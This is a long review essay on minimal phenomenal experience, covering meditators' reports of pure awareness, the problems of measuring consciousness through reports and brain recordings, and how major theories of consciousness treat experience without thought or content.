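# Minimal phenomenal experience: what consciousness without thought is and how it is measured

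## Experience, thought and report

Minimal phenomenal experience is the simplest form of conscious experience, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists look for it, hoping that such a simple case will show what consciousness requires apart from the seeing, remembering and planning that normally come with it. In *The Elephant and the Blind*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2024) proposes as a candidate a state that meditators have described for centuries. In this state, which researchers call pure awareness, a person is awake and aware but has little or no thought, perception or sense of self. The search also matters to medicine, because doctors have to judge whether patients who cannot speak or move experience anything.

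For *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, Gamma and Metzinger (2021) surveyed meditators online and invited them to describe such an episode in their own words. One respondent wrote that after some minutes of "thought storm" an absolute calm set in: "No thought waves, no physical sensation, breathing is calm and slow." The respondent's whole attention was on the silence.

This report may not describe an experience at all. It is also odd, since somebody with no physical sensation could hardly feel that their breathing was slow. Perhaps the writer only meant that no sensation stood out, or worked out afterwards that their breathing had been slow. The writer may also have dozed for a minute, or had thoughts and forgotten them. Or there may briefly have been no experience, and the writer may have filled the gap later with "silence", a common word in meditation teaching.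 Metzinger treats such accounts as good evidence of how things seemed to the people who wrote them, but accepts that anyone can be wrong about the contents of their own mind.

### Four things that usually go together

A woman hears her phone ring. She is awake, she experiences the sound, she thinks "that's my phone", and she can tell somebody about it. In ordinary life these four things occur together, and everyday speech uses the word "conscious" for all of them, but some can occur without the others.

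*Preliminaries to artificial consciousness* (Evers, Farisco and colleagues, 2024) sets out the terms doctors use to distinguish wakefulness, a person's level of vigilance, from awareness, the content of what the person experiences. In these terms, a dreamer has awareness but not wakefulness.

In the reverse case, a patient with a severe brain injury is awake at times but does nothing that suggests awareness. Doctors used to call this condition the vegetative state and now call it unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Evers and colleagues define it as wakefulness without awareness. In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) say instead that these patients show no *behaviour* suggestive of awareness. This more careful wording is better because an observer at the bedside sees only behaviour, and whether some of these patients have experiences anyway is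 an open question.

People absorbed in one thing can experience another without thinking about it. The philosopher Ned Block gives an example in *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness* (1994). You are deep in conversation, and at noon you suddenly realise that a pneumatic drill is digging up the street outside your window and has been for some time. According to Block, you heard the noise all along but had no thought about it until noon.

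People may fail to report an experience because they have forgotten it. A sleeper woken in the middle of a dream will often describe it, but the same sleeper left until morning may sincerely say "I didn't dream". (Some people say in the morning that they dreamed but can't remember what about, which sleep researchers call a white dream.) Metzinger raises the same worry about anaesthesia, where some drugs might work only by blocking the memory of a kind of twilight state. When someone later says they experienced nothing, this is primarily evidence about what they remember. It is evidence about what they experienced during the night or the operation only if their memory was intact.

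### Phenomenal and access consciousness

Block calls consciousness a "mongrel" concept and separates two ideas that people conflate. *Phenomenal consciousness* is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as when one tastes something or feels pain. Block does not believe this can be defined without circularity and uses examples instead. *Access consciousness* is defined by how a state's content can be used. A state is access-conscious if its content is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block does not require speech, because chimpanzees cannot talk and some of their states ought to count, but thinks that reportability is often the best practical guide to access.

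A report is primarily a sign of access. It is a sign of experience only so far as experience and access go together, and there are reasons to doubt that they always do. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex have a blind area in their visual field. They say they see nothing there, yet when an experimenter makes them guess, some of them can tell a horizontal line from a vertical one well above chance. Block does not count this ability, called blindsight, as access because the patients cannot use the information unprompted. A thirsty patient, for example, would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. But Block imagines a "super-blindsighter" who learns to prompt himself, so that the knowledge of a line comes to mind with no visual experience. That would be access without experience, though Block knows of no real case.

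The drill is meant to be the opposite, experience without access. Block concedes that the example rests on introspection, which he calls the first word on the matter and not the last. He avoids a more familiar example, the refrigerator whose hum people notice only when it stops, because habituation may have removed the experience of the hum and left only an experience of the change. A critic can say much the same about the drill. Evers and colleagues describe researchers who deny that phenomenal consciousness is separate and speak of levels of access instead. On this view, a person may have access to an experience without always being able to put it into words. The drill does establish that experience and access are different *ideas*. One of the main disagreements among theories of consciousness is whether a brain ever produces one without the other.

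In Block's account, an access-conscious state is always a consciousness *of* something, because only a content can be used in reasoning, but phenomenal consciousness need not be of anything. This matters for pure awareness because it allows for an experience with no content. Such an experience would provide nothing to reason or talk about while it lasted, and a person could report it only through something else, such as a later thought that it had been quiet.

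### Comparing brains with and without an experience

The standard way to look for experience in the brain is the contrast method, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in the 1980s. It compares trials where an experience is present with trials where it is absent, while keeping as much else as possible the same. Michel describes a typical session in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*. A shape flashes on a screen, and a second image follows quickly to mask it. The participant presses one button to answer "square or diamond?" and another to answer "seen or guessed?", and does this about two thousand times. The participant may see the flash on one trial and miss an identical flash on another. If the experimenter also records brain activity, the average difference between the recordings from "seen" and "guessed" trials is a clue to what the brain does when the person sees.

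Researchers hope to find a *neural correlate* of consciousness this way, meaning the smallest set of brain events sufficient for a given experience. Francis Crick and Christof Koch called for a search for such correlates in 1990, partly because new imaging methods had made one feasible, as Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) recount in *Consciousness science*. As a candidate, they proposed cells in the sensory areas of the cortex firing together 35 to 75 times a second. Block objected that nobody could explain why a rhythm at that speed should feel like anything, or why 110 times a second would not do as well. The objection applies to correlates in general, because an investigator can know which brain events go with an experience without knowing why they do.

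A more practical problem is that subtraction removes only what "seen" and "guessed" trials have in common, and they differ in more than the seeing. Conscious perception sets off further processes, and the design of the experiment adds others, including those involved in making the report. *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* classifies all of these separately from the true correlates of consciousness.

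Other researchers compare whole states, such as waking with deep sleep or general anaesthesia. These states differ in much more than consciousness, since the waking person is also looking around, thinking and remembering. Winter, LeVan and colleagues (2020), in *Content-Free Awareness*, argued for a more direct approach, which is to record someone who is conscious but reports no content and compare that with the same person at ordinary rest. Pure awareness is scientifically attractive mainly because, if the reports are right, much of the perception, thought and memory that complicates other comparisons is already absent.

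Many of the recordings come from electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG). In EEG, electrodes on the scalp pick up the small voltages produced when large numbers of neurons in the cortex are active in step. In MEG, sensors around the head pick up the magnetic fields produced by the same kind of activity. Both methods track changes from one millisecond to the next. The result is a jagged wave, which a standard calculation (the Fourier transform) splits into slower and faster components. Researchers group these components into *frequency bands*, measured in hertz (cycles per second): delta below about 4, theta from 4 to 8, alpha from 8 to 12, beta from 12 to about 30, and gamma above that. The strength of the signal within a band is called its power.

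Neither method can locate a signal's source in the brain with certainty, because different arrangements of currents inside the head can produce the same pattern outside it, and activity deep in the brain reaches the sensors only weakly. No frequency band is a sign of experience by itself. Winter and colleagues found no signs of sleep in their meditator's EEG, which supports the meditator's claim to have been awake but leaves open whether there was an experience. Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues found in *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index* that resting rhythms can be a poor guide to whether the brain is capable of consciousness in patients who show brief, unsteady signs of awareness.

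### The calibration problem

All these methods depend on somebody to say which recordings came with an experience. In the flash experiment, the participant does this by pressing "seen". Bayne and colleagues point out that researchers have no independent way to check who is conscious, and would not need a test if they had one. Researchers therefore develop each measure on people who can report, then apply it to people who cannot.

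The perturbational complexity index measures how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto and colleagues (2016) first tested it on 150 people who could confirm by report whether they had been conscious, and found a cut-off that separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error. They then tested 43 patients in a vegetative state, nine of whom scored in the conscious range. Those nine may well have experiences that they cannot express, but the cut-off was shown to be error-free in a different group of people. Even in that group, someone who reported no experience after waking may have had one and forgotten it.

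Some philosophers think the problem has no solution. Elizabeth Irvine argues that if introspection is the only way to investigate experience, nobody can show that an introspective report is mistaken, because there is nothing to compare it with. Michel disagrees and describes two ways to calibrate reports. One is to check whether several procedures that rest on different assumptions agree, because steady agreement would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence. The other is to learn what distorts reports and correct for it. Sceptics answer that blindsight rules out the obvious procedure to compare with introspection, which is testing whether people can tell stimuli apart, and that introspection is too complex to model. Michel still concludes that calibration in the field is sound. *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (2025) finds that answer insufficient.

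The dispute is also empirical. In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2025) showed that punishing participants with unpleasant sounds or lost money changes how clear a stimulus has to be before they rate it as clear. In *Comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures'*, Sandberg and Overgaard (2025) replied that researchers have known about such limits for decades and still use reports.

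Bayne and colleagues find encouragement in the history of the thermometer. The makers of early thermometers had no accurate one to check them against, so they began with what felt hot and cold. Eventually the instruments became good enough to correct those feelings. Tests for consciousness might improve in the same way if researchers start with healthy adults, move outward to the groups most like them, check the tests against one another and revise as they go. The plan assumes that consciousness, like heat, has a single underlying nature that tests can detect, which may be true, but nobody has shown it yet.

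Pure awareness is a hard case to start with. In the flash experiment, the experimenter knows what was on the screen. If people are right more often when they say "seen" than when they say "guessed", that is evidence that the word tracks something, and careless button presses average out across two thousand trials. A silent minute in meditation has no stimulus to be right or wrong about, and it may not happen again for months. The reports can also contain little detail. Metzinger prints one survey respondent's description as "I experienced deep silence". Reports come late too, since thinking "now my mind is silent" would break the silence, and the survey respondents were describing a remembered episode. Unresponsive patients give no report.

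An investigator who wants to get from such reports to a conclusion about consciousness has a good deal to do, and the order matters:

1. Ask whether an experience depends on a thought about it. If it always does, awareness without any thought is impossible and the reports need another explanation.
2. Decide what would count as minimal consciousness, so that two laboratories do not look for different things under one name.
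3. Work out what the simplest sense of self is and how to test for it, since many meditators say that theirs disappeared.
4. Collect reports, preferably with questions that do not supply the answer.
5. Rule out sleep, forgetting and plain gaps in experience.
6. Record the brain during the state.
7. Separate the signs of experience in those recordings from the signs of reporting it.
8. Take the measures that survive to people who cannot answer.

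## Whether experience depends on thought about it

A meditator might spend several minutes awake without a single thought and report this accurately. Whether the meditator was conscious during those minutes still depends on what consciousness is, and an investigator who holds a theory of consciousness has usually settled that in advance. *Are There Pure Conscious Events?* (Gennaro, 2008) discusses the theory that a mental state is conscious only when a thought about it accompanies it. Some writers on mysticism describe conscious events without concepts or content, and Gennaro concludes that either these events fit the theory or there is serious reason to doubt that they are conscious at all. It is hard to imagine a report that could count against the theory on those terms.

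Other theories also face few hard tests. According to a survey that *Consciousness science* cites, only 15% of experiments on theories of consciousness challenged a theory. Researchers designed 35% of the experiments to test a theory's predictions, and just 7% tested more than one theory at once.

### Higher-order theory

People perceive a good deal without being conscious of it. A driver deep in conversation "comes to" after several miles with no memory of the road, but must have been seeing it to stay on it. A patient known as D.F., who had damage to both temporal lobes, could not tell which way a slot was turned, yet could post a letter through one almost normally. Higher-order theorists hold that a conscious perception differs from these because the person is aware of having it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, Carruthers and Gennaro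 (2026) call this the *transitivity principle*: a conscious state is one "whose subject is, in some way, aware of being in it". A perception of the road is a *first-order* state because it represents the world, and a representation of that perception is a *higher-order* state.

In David Rosenthal's version, which is the most prominent, a mental state is conscious when it causes a thought that one is in that state, provided that the person does not reach the thought by conscious inference. Someone whose psychoanalyst convinces them that they want to kill their boss has a thought about the desire, but may still not feel it. The higher-order thought is normally unconscious. It becomes conscious only if a further thought represents it, as happens in introspection, so the theory does not need an endless series of conscious thoughts.

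Higher-order thought theory therefore does not simply rule out experience without thought. When a woman hears her phone and thinks "that's my phone", her conscious thought is about the phone. The higher-order thought would be more like "I am hearing a ringing", and she would not notice having it. Similarly, a meditator who reports "no thought waves" is describing the absence of thoughts they would have noticed. An unconscious higher-order thought could have been present throughout, and even an honest report would not reveal it.

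Some versions of higher-order theory require less than a thought. In *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, Brown, Lau and LeDoux object that critics have made the theory sound more intellectual than it is. In one version they describe, perceptual reality monitoring, an automatic mechanism only has to pick out activity in the brain's sensory areas for the content of that activity to become conscious. This requires no concepts or effort. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has defended a version in which a perception is conscious if it is *available* to cause a higher-order thought, even if that thought never occurs. On that version, a person could have experiences without any thoughts, conscious or unconscious.

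Most versions of higher-order theory need a first-order state for the higher-order state to be about. If a meditator has stopped perceiving and thinking, the higher-order state has to be about something else, perhaps the state of being alert.

### Three rival theories

Baars's global workspace theory ties consciousness to how widely information spreads in the brain. In the neuronal version, as the 2026 review *Illuminating consciousness* summarises it, processing stays local and unconscious until information reaches a threshold. Activity then "ignites", and the information becomes available across the brain. Brown and colleagues, who hold a higher-order view, say that the workspace spreads much the same signal to more places, whereas a higher-order state is a new representation *about* the signal. On the workspace theory, a musical tone could therefore be conscious without any thought about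 hearing it.

But Srinivasan (2020) observes in *Consciousness Without Content* that during consciousness without content, the brain would be broadcasting nothing, which seems to contradict workspace theory. A defender could suggest that the brain broadcasts a representation of the empty workspace, but that representation would also be content. Baars is nonetheless sympathetic to contentless consciousness, and Srinivasan thinks its implications for the theory still need to be worked out.

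In the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, experience does not require broadcast. When light reaches the eye, lower visual areas send a signal to higher ones, which send signals back. The lower areas then feed forward again, and this loop amplifies the original signal. Lamme proposes to define consciousness as this looping activity. According to Block (2007), in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh*, Lamme claims only that nothing else would put the study of consciousness on a scientific footing, not that the definition is correct. If loops in sensory areas are enough, a person can experience a sound or a colour without thinking about it or being able to report it. The theory explains much less about awareness without perception, because it describes experience in terms of perceiving.

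Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, begins with experience and works back to the brain. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) list five properties that they think every possible experience has: it exists for its subject, and it is specific, unified, definite and structured. They then look for physical systems with matching properties. The parts of such a system must affect one another so much that the whole has more causal power over itself than the sum of what the parts have separately. To measure this, one finds the cut through the system that makes the least difference and calculates how much causal power is lost. If two halves never influence each other, separating them loses nothing, so they do not form a single conscious system. According to Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic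 Structure*, the cerebellum does not support consciousness, despite having far more neurons than the cortex, because it consists largely of modules that work independently.

Thought plays no special part in this theory, so it allows awareness without thought, but not without *content*, because every experience must have a structure. In a footnote on pure awareness, Tononi and colleagues write that people who call the state contentless do experience something like a vast expanse, often a "luminous" one. An expanse is a structured content. In 2016, however, Tononi and other co-authors described meditators reaching "naked awareness" without content, in a passage that Srinivasan quotes. Perhaps only the wording changed, since "content" can mean objects and thoughts. Still, the theory requires the later description, which does not come from asking the meditators whether they really experienced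 an expanse.

All four theories allow a person to be awake and aware without conscious thoughts. They disagree about what else experience requires, and about whether any experience could remain without content.

| Theory | What makes a state conscious | Awake, with no conscious thoughts | Awake, with no content at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order theory | The mind represents itself as being in that state | Possible, usually with an unnoticed higher-order state | Possible in Rosenthal's version; impossible in versions that need a first-order state |
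| Global workspace theory | The brain broadcasts its content widely | Possible if the brain broadcasts something else, such as a sound | Apparently impossible |
| Recurrent processing theory | Signals loop between higher and lower sensory areas | Possible while such loops continue | No clear prediction |
| Integrated information theory | The system has causal power over itself that no cut leaves intact | Possible | Impossible; a bare expanse counts as content |

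### Infants, animals and empty thoughts

A common objection to higher-order theory is that it denies experience to creatures that plainly seem to have it. A cat with a burnt paw appears to be in pain, but it probably has no concept of pain or of experience. Researchers dispute whether even chimpanzees can think about experiences as such. Block similarly argues that newborns may well have sensations without thoughts about them, if higher-order thoughts depend on the frontal areas. The number of synapses in sensory areas relative to frontal areas peaks in early infancy, as does relative energy use.

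Gennaro replies that animals need only simple concepts, such as *seeing green* in place of *experience of green*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty with this reply. If an animal understands seeing only as a matter of where eyes point, it is not thinking about a mental state, but if it understands seeing as a mental state, the concept is no longer so simple. Gennaro also cites scrub jays, which return alone to food that they hid in front of other animals and hide it somewhere new, as if they knew what the others had seen. A sceptic can explain this without assuming that the jays think about minds, for example by proposing that they follow a rule of moving food they hid when other animals were present.

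Brown and colleagues leave the question of animals open, but suggest that some may have primitive forms of awareness, for example of their bodies, without higher-order representation. If this awareness is felt, it is an exception to the theory, and pure awareness might be another. The objection mainly threatens versions of the theory that require concepts, and it relies on the conviction that newborns and cats feel things, which we cannot confirm by asking them.

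Another objection is that a higher-order thought can misrepresent the state it is about. Someone's visual system might register green while they have the higher-order thought that they are seeing red, or they might have that thought with no visual state at all. Would that person have an experience?

Rosenthal accepts that they would, and gives the example of dental patients who feel pain when the drill starts although the nerves in the tooth are dead. Fear, noise and vibration lead them to think that they are in pain. Once somebody explains that the nerves are dead, they feel only the vibration. Critics reply that the patients may be vividly imagining pain, or that expecting pain may produce a real first-order pain, much as a placebo can relieve pain. Block adds that merely thinking one is in pain should not feel awful the way pain does. Gennaro, though a higher-order theorist, also rejects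 Rosenthal's answer and insists that a conscious state requires both the thought and its target to exist.

In *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, Lau and Brown argue on empirical grounds that conscious experience can occur without first-order representations. Brown goes further than Rosenthal and holds that the higher-order state is itself the experience, whether or not the state it represents exists. Rosenthal objects that there is rarely anything it is like to be in a higher-order state.

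This disagreement determines what higher-order theory implies about contentless experience. In Rosenthal's version, an unconscious thought that one is aware could be enough for an experience that seems empty, even without an underlying perception or feeling. In Gennaro's version, a person with only that thought would have no experience. Block's point about awfulness is weaker here than it is for pain, because an empty state involves little feeling to explain, although some meditators report bliss.

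### How much people see at a glance

A person looking down on a city from a high window seems to see hundreds of trees, cars and roofs at once. If experiencing each detail requires a higher-order thought, the brain must be producing an implausible number of them. One reply is that people experience much less at any moment than they suppose. Both sides draw on an experiment from 1960.

Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, asked why people who glimpse a card of letters insist that they saw more than they can remember. Five trained subjects looked at cards for 50 milliseconds. When they tried to write down everything, they got about 4.3 symbols right on average, and they did no better when the cards had more symbols. Changing the length of the flash from 15 milliseconds to half a second made little difference.

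Sperling then asked for only part of the card. The largest cards had twelve symbols in three rows of four, with two letters and two numbers in each row. As the flash ended, a high, middle or low tone told the subject which row to write down. Because the subject could not know beforehand which row the tone would pick, Sperling treated the answer as a random sample, much as an exam samples what a student knows. The calculation is simple:

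symbols available = average number correct in the chosen row × 3

The average was 9.1 of the 12 symbols, and individual subjects ranged from 8.1 to 11.0. This means subjects could report about three of the four symbols in whichever row the tone indicated. When the tone came a second late, accuracy fell to 38%, or about 4.6 symbols, close to what subjects reported when asked for the whole card. So for a fraction of a second, the visual system holds about twice as much as the person can report.

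Block concludes that experience *overflows* access, meaning that people experience more than they can report or reason about. The subjects say they see all or nearly all of the characters, and the tone experiment supports this by showing that detailed information about every row was available. Block argues that they see the particular shapes, but working memory, which holds information for immediate use, has room for only about four of them, so the rest are lost when subjects have to identify what they have seen. If this is right, an experience need not enter the global workspace, and it is difficult to maintain that every detail of an experience needs its own higher-order thought. Block somewhat overstates the result by saying that subjects could report "all or almost all" of a row, since Sperling's average was about three out of four, but the argument does not depend on perfect scores.

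The main reply is that the numbers are correct but don't measure experience. In *No watershed for overflow*, Phillips (2016) argues that the evidence is equally consistent with a view on which the brain registers most of the letters unconsciously, while the person experiences only the gist, something like rows of letter-shaped marks. On this view, the tone then determines which of the registered letters become conscious as particular letters. The tone can do this after the flash has ended if conscious perception takes a moment to form.

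Brown and colleagues attribute subjects' conviction that they saw everything to *subjective inflation*. Most people have the impression of vivid colour right out to the edge of their visual field, although colour processing there is relatively weak. At the edge of vision or outside their attention, they are also more likely to report things that are not there. Block answers that colour vision at the edge is quite good if an experimenter enlarges the coloured patches. Brown and colleagues reply that objects in ordinary life do not grow as they move to one side. Critics have also suggested that people are merely too ready to answer "yes", but the effect persisted through training with extensive feedback, which should have corrected a simple habit of answering.

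Inflation may well explain why people feel they saw the whole card in detail, but it cannot by itself explain Sperling's estimate of 9.1 letters, because nobody can name three letters from a vague impression of them. Anyone who denies overflow therefore also has to assume a large unconscious store, as Phillips does.

In a 2014 study that Phillips examines, Bronfman and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a grid of 24 coloured letters. Subjects concentrated on one row and had to recall a letter from it. They could also judge whether the colours in the other rows were varied or similar, and doing so did not worsen their memory for the letters. The researchers argued that judging variety requires the brain to register individual colours, and that the subjects must have experienced those colours. Phillips accepts the first claim but rejects the second, because the subjects may have experienced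 only "various colours", which the brain worked out from details that never became conscious.

So both sides agree about what the brain registers but disagree about how much of it the person experiences. Phillips concludes that nobody yet knows how to get beyond introspection on this question. Block is more hopeful, and would choose whichever theory best explains the evidence from psychology and neuroscience together, without waiting for a direct measure of experience. Phillips is right that these experiments do not establish overflow, but they do not establish the gist view either.

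The disagreement affects how to interpret a meditator's report of silence. If Block is right, a meditator who reports "no physical sensation" may have had many bodily sensations without access to them. On the gist view, the same report is better evidence that detailed sensations were absent. Neither view shows that there can be experience without content, because a letter that someone sees but cannot name is still part of what they experience.

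### What would count for or against each theory

Brown and colleagues accept that higher-order theory makes the risky prediction that experience should sometimes change with the higher-order state while the first-order state stays the same. They cite studies in which magnetic pulses to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, changed subjective aspects of perception. An experience that survived the loss of every higher-order representation would refute the theory, but it would be hard to recognise because higher-order theorists disagree about which brain activity carries these representations. Most of them give the prefrontal cortex a key role, but Brown and colleagues do not count reduced activity there during dreams or psychedelic states as evidence against the theory. A recording of a meditator's brain activity could test the theory only if its supporters specified the relevant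 activity beforehand.

Global workspace theory would gain support if ignition accompanied experience even when people did not have to report anything, which is one reason to run experiments without reports. An experience that the brain did not broadcast would count against the theory, and so would broadcast information that nobody experienced. Brown and colleagues think visual memory may provide an example of the second. Some people remember a shape by picturing it vividly, while others remember it just as well with no image, so the information seems equally available to both groups despite their different experiences. A workspace theorist could answer that the groups broadcast different things, perhaps a picture and a description. To test this, researchers would need to identify what each group broadcasts without relying on what people say they experience.

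Looping activity in a sensory area without experience, or experience without that activity, would count against recurrent processing theory. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex still have visual experiences, which is hard to reconcile with any version of the theory that requires feedback to that area. Cases of brain activity without reported experience are harder to interpret. Block discusses a patient, G.K., whose brain was active in an area that responds to faces although G.K. reported seeing no face. The activity and the report are consistent with either of two conclusions, that this activity is not enough for experience or that G.K. had an experience without access to it.

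According to Grasso and colleagues, integrated information theory predicts that changing the causal connections in the relevant part of the brain will change what a person experiences, even when activity and behaviour stay comparable. For example, stimulating neighbouring points in the visual field together should distort the apparent distance between them. Failure to find such effects would be evidence against the theory. The theory also predicts that the back of the cortex can support experience without broadcasting or monitoring by the prefrontal cortex, which the Cogitate collaboration set out to test.

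Pure awareness offers another test, because Grasso and colleagues connect deep meditation with an experience of pure extension in space. An interviewer could ask experienced meditators whether the state had any spatial extent, without suggesting that it should. If they consistently said it had none, that would count against describing the state as a luminous expanse. A state with no structure of any kind would contradict one of the theory's axioms.

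## Deciding what counts as minimal consciousness

Studies of "minimal consciousness" can be about two different things. Some examine experiences thought to contain very little, such as that of a meditator who reports being awake with an empty mind. Others examine brain-injured patients whom doctors call minimally conscious because they show few signs of awareness. Such a patient might only occasionally follow a moving mirror with her eyes, yet she may be experiencing a great deal.

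### Minimal in what respect

Researchers who study meditation usually use "minimal" to mean the least *content*, with no thoughts, sights, sounds, bodily feelings or mental pictures. Others mean the least *structure*, the framework in which contents normally appear. Someone lying in a dark, silent room has little content but a lot of structure, because they still feel that they are somebody, in a particular place, with time passing. A state could lose that sense of self, place and time too.

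Those who start from the brain often mean the simplest nervous system, or the smallest part of a human one, that can produce any experience. In medicine, "minimal" describes only the evidence. Doctors diagnose a *minimally conscious state* when a patient shows slight, often inconsistent but definite signs of awareness, such as obeying a simple instruction only some of the time.

A state can be minimal in one respect and not in another, so researchers have to choose which respect matters for their study. Experience without thought may require an adult brain with an intact cortex and years of training, while a much simpler brain might produce a jumbled experience of hunger, light and fear.

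"The simplest experience" could mean a state that occurs by itself or an ingredient of every experience. A state can be the simplest without being part of all the others, just as hydrogen is the simplest atom but iron atoms do not contain hydrogen atoms. If meditators do reach the simplest possible experience, researchers would still have to show that the same thing is present in ordinary experiences, such as seeing a bus. Metzinger acknowledges that there may also be several equally simple experiences that are quite unlike one another.

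### Metzinger's minimal model

The philosopher Jennifer Windt introduced the term "minimal phenomenal experience" (MPE) in *Just in time* (2015), a paper on dreamless sleep. Metzinger adopted the term in *Minimal phenomenal experience* (2020) but started from meditation rather than sleep. The name echoes "minimal phenomenal selfhood", the simplest sense of being someone, which Metzinger and the neuroscientist Olaf Blanke had tried to define in 2009.

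Metzinger wants to explain consciousness with a *minimal model*, which leaves out everything that makes no difference to the thing it explains. The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas while ignoring the shape of its molecules, and it works well for most gases under ordinary conditions. To model consciousness this way, researchers would first describe experience with everything inessential removed, then look for the causes that determine whether that bare experience occurs. They could add the finer details of the brain later. Robert Forman, a scholar of religion, made a similar proposal in 1998, comparing contentless states to *E. coli*, the simple bacterium from which biologists learned much about the genes of more complex species.

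A minimal model of consciousness could succeed even if nobody had ever had an experience with nothing in it, just as the ideal gas law is useful even though no real gas is ideal. Metzinger thinks, however, that reports of pure awareness may be the most direct route to such a model. He draws six features, which he calls constraints, from sixteen descriptions that range from an eighth-century Tibetan text to modern accounts of meditation.

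*Wakefulness* is the experience of being awake and alert. Meditators mention it more than anything else. Doctors use the same word for a level of vigilance, whether or not it comes with any experience.

*Low complexity* means little or no thought, perception or emotion, and it comes in degrees. Someone doing walking meditation with a quiet mind still sees the path and feels their feet on it, whereas in what Metzinger calls *full absorption*, only wakefulness is left. Metzinger applies the term MPE to both, so researchers have to specify which one they are studying.

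*Self-luminosity* is a quality that Tibetan writers describe as radiance or clear light. The term may be a metaphor for the idea that awareness makes itself known without a separate act of looking, as a candle in a dark room makes itself visible along with the furniture. Western meditators seldom mention this quality, and Metzinger accepts that it may not belong in the final definition.

*Introspective availability* means that a person can sometimes attend to awareness itself. Here Metzinger relies on the philosopher G. E. Moore, who asked in 1903 what sensations of blue and green have in common. Moore wrote that when we try to inspect this common element, it seems to vanish and we see only the blue. But he thought we can make it out if we look attentively enough and know there is something to look for. In meditation, trying hard is counterproductive because effort brings back the sense of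 someone trying.

*Epistemicity* is a feeling of knowing that is not about anything in particular. It resembles the confidence that a forgotten name is about to come back, except that there is no name to recall. Metzinger stresses that this is only a feeling; people also have it in delusions.

The sixth constraint, *transparency/opacity*, concerns whether an experience seems to be a representation. Seeing a tree is normally transparent, because one seems to be in direct contact with the tree. A thought is opaque, because the thinker can tell that it is a thought and could be false. Awareness itself is normally transparent, like a clean window. Metzinger predicts that if awareness became opaque while someone was looking around, everything they saw would seem to be made of it.

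A state qualifies if it has enough of these six features to a high enough degree, and different states can qualify with different combinations. This suits the untidy reports, but two laboratories could adopt the definition and still study different states. They would have to add their own cut-offs, such as no perception at all for at least a minute.

### The brain's model of its own alertness

Metzinger also offers a hypothesis about what a person in pure awareness is experiencing. It depends on distinguishing three things that "awake" can mean. *Arousal* is the cortex's physical level of activation. *Tonic alertness* is the ability to stay ready to respond for minutes or hours without an outside prompt, as a night watchman does on a quiet shift. A bang outside would add a brief burst of *phasic* alertness. *Wakefulness*, in Metzinger's usage, is the experience of being awake.

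Metzinger's argument is roughly that the brain has to control its own arousal, for example to keep a regular cycle of sleep and waking. To do this it needs an estimate of how alert it is, which it revises as new signals arrive. Metzinger calls this estimate a "Bayesian representation". It represents a readiness to perceive and think, not anything perceived or thought. It has no location or parts, and it changes slowly. Metzinger proposes that the experience of wakefulness is this estimate. On this view, it accompanies all our experiences, but we overlook it because we are also thinking and perceiving. If thoughts and perceptions fade, only the estimate remains, and the meditator reports being aware of nothing.

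More abstractly, the brain is modelling an "unpartitioned epistemic space", everything the organism could come to know at that moment, before it is divided into knower and known. This would explain the feeling of knowing without an object, since the model amounts to an expectation that knowledge is available. It would also allow for pure awareness during sleep, when the model would be wrong and the sleeper would be hallucinating wakefulness.

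The hypothesis fits the reports well, but Metzinger built it to fit them, and nobody has identified the estimate in the brain. The hypothesis is also hard to test from outside because the estimate can be wrong. Neither a drowsy person who reports vivid wakefulness nor an alert person who reports none would refute it. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to find the estimate and alter it while leaving alertness unchanged.

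The brain also regulates blood pressure, presumably using some internal estimate, but nobody experiences blood pressure as such. Metzinger would answer that alertness is special because it makes it possible to know things. That is a real difference, but it does not explain why we feel one estimate and not the other.

In *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, Agarwal and Edelman (2020) apply the concept of MPE to artificial systems. They suggest that a conscious machine would not suffer if it identified with bare awareness instead of with a self.

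### Time with nothing in it

Windt proposes a different minimum, *pure subjective temporality*, which is a bare sense of "now" without any events or self.

Windt uses dreams to argue that the simplest experience would be a sense of "now" alone. Even in the barest dream, with no images and no dream body, the dreamer feels located somewhere at some time, if only as a point in empty space. Windt treats this sense of location in space and time as the dividing line between dreaming and dreamless sleep, and asks what experience could remain beyond it. A felt "here" seems to require a rudimentary self who is here, but a felt "now" does not. We can also conceive of an experience without a place, as some thoughts seem to be, but hardly of one without time. On this account the "now" has some duration, and in the simplest state it would stretch out indefinitely, with no sense of one moment following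 another.

Integrated information theorists describe pure awareness as an expanse and treat bare space as the simplest experience. Metzinger includes the absence of time among the marks of pure awareness. *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience Project*, by the MPE Network, the research group he founded, lists as a background assumption that consciousness requires no self, no representation of time and no location in space. This is a reasonable working assumption, but researchers who build it into a study's definition cannot then report it as a finding.

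Windt is right not to put much weight on the argument from what we can conceive. Every experience presumably lasts for some time, but the person having it need not be aware of how long it lasts, or of time at all. Windt looks instead for actual cases and suggests three: lucid dreams without imagery, white dreams, and people with insomnia who are convinced they lay awake when recordings show they slept. None of these is clearly an experience of time alone, since the people with insomnia, for instance, may have been thinking.

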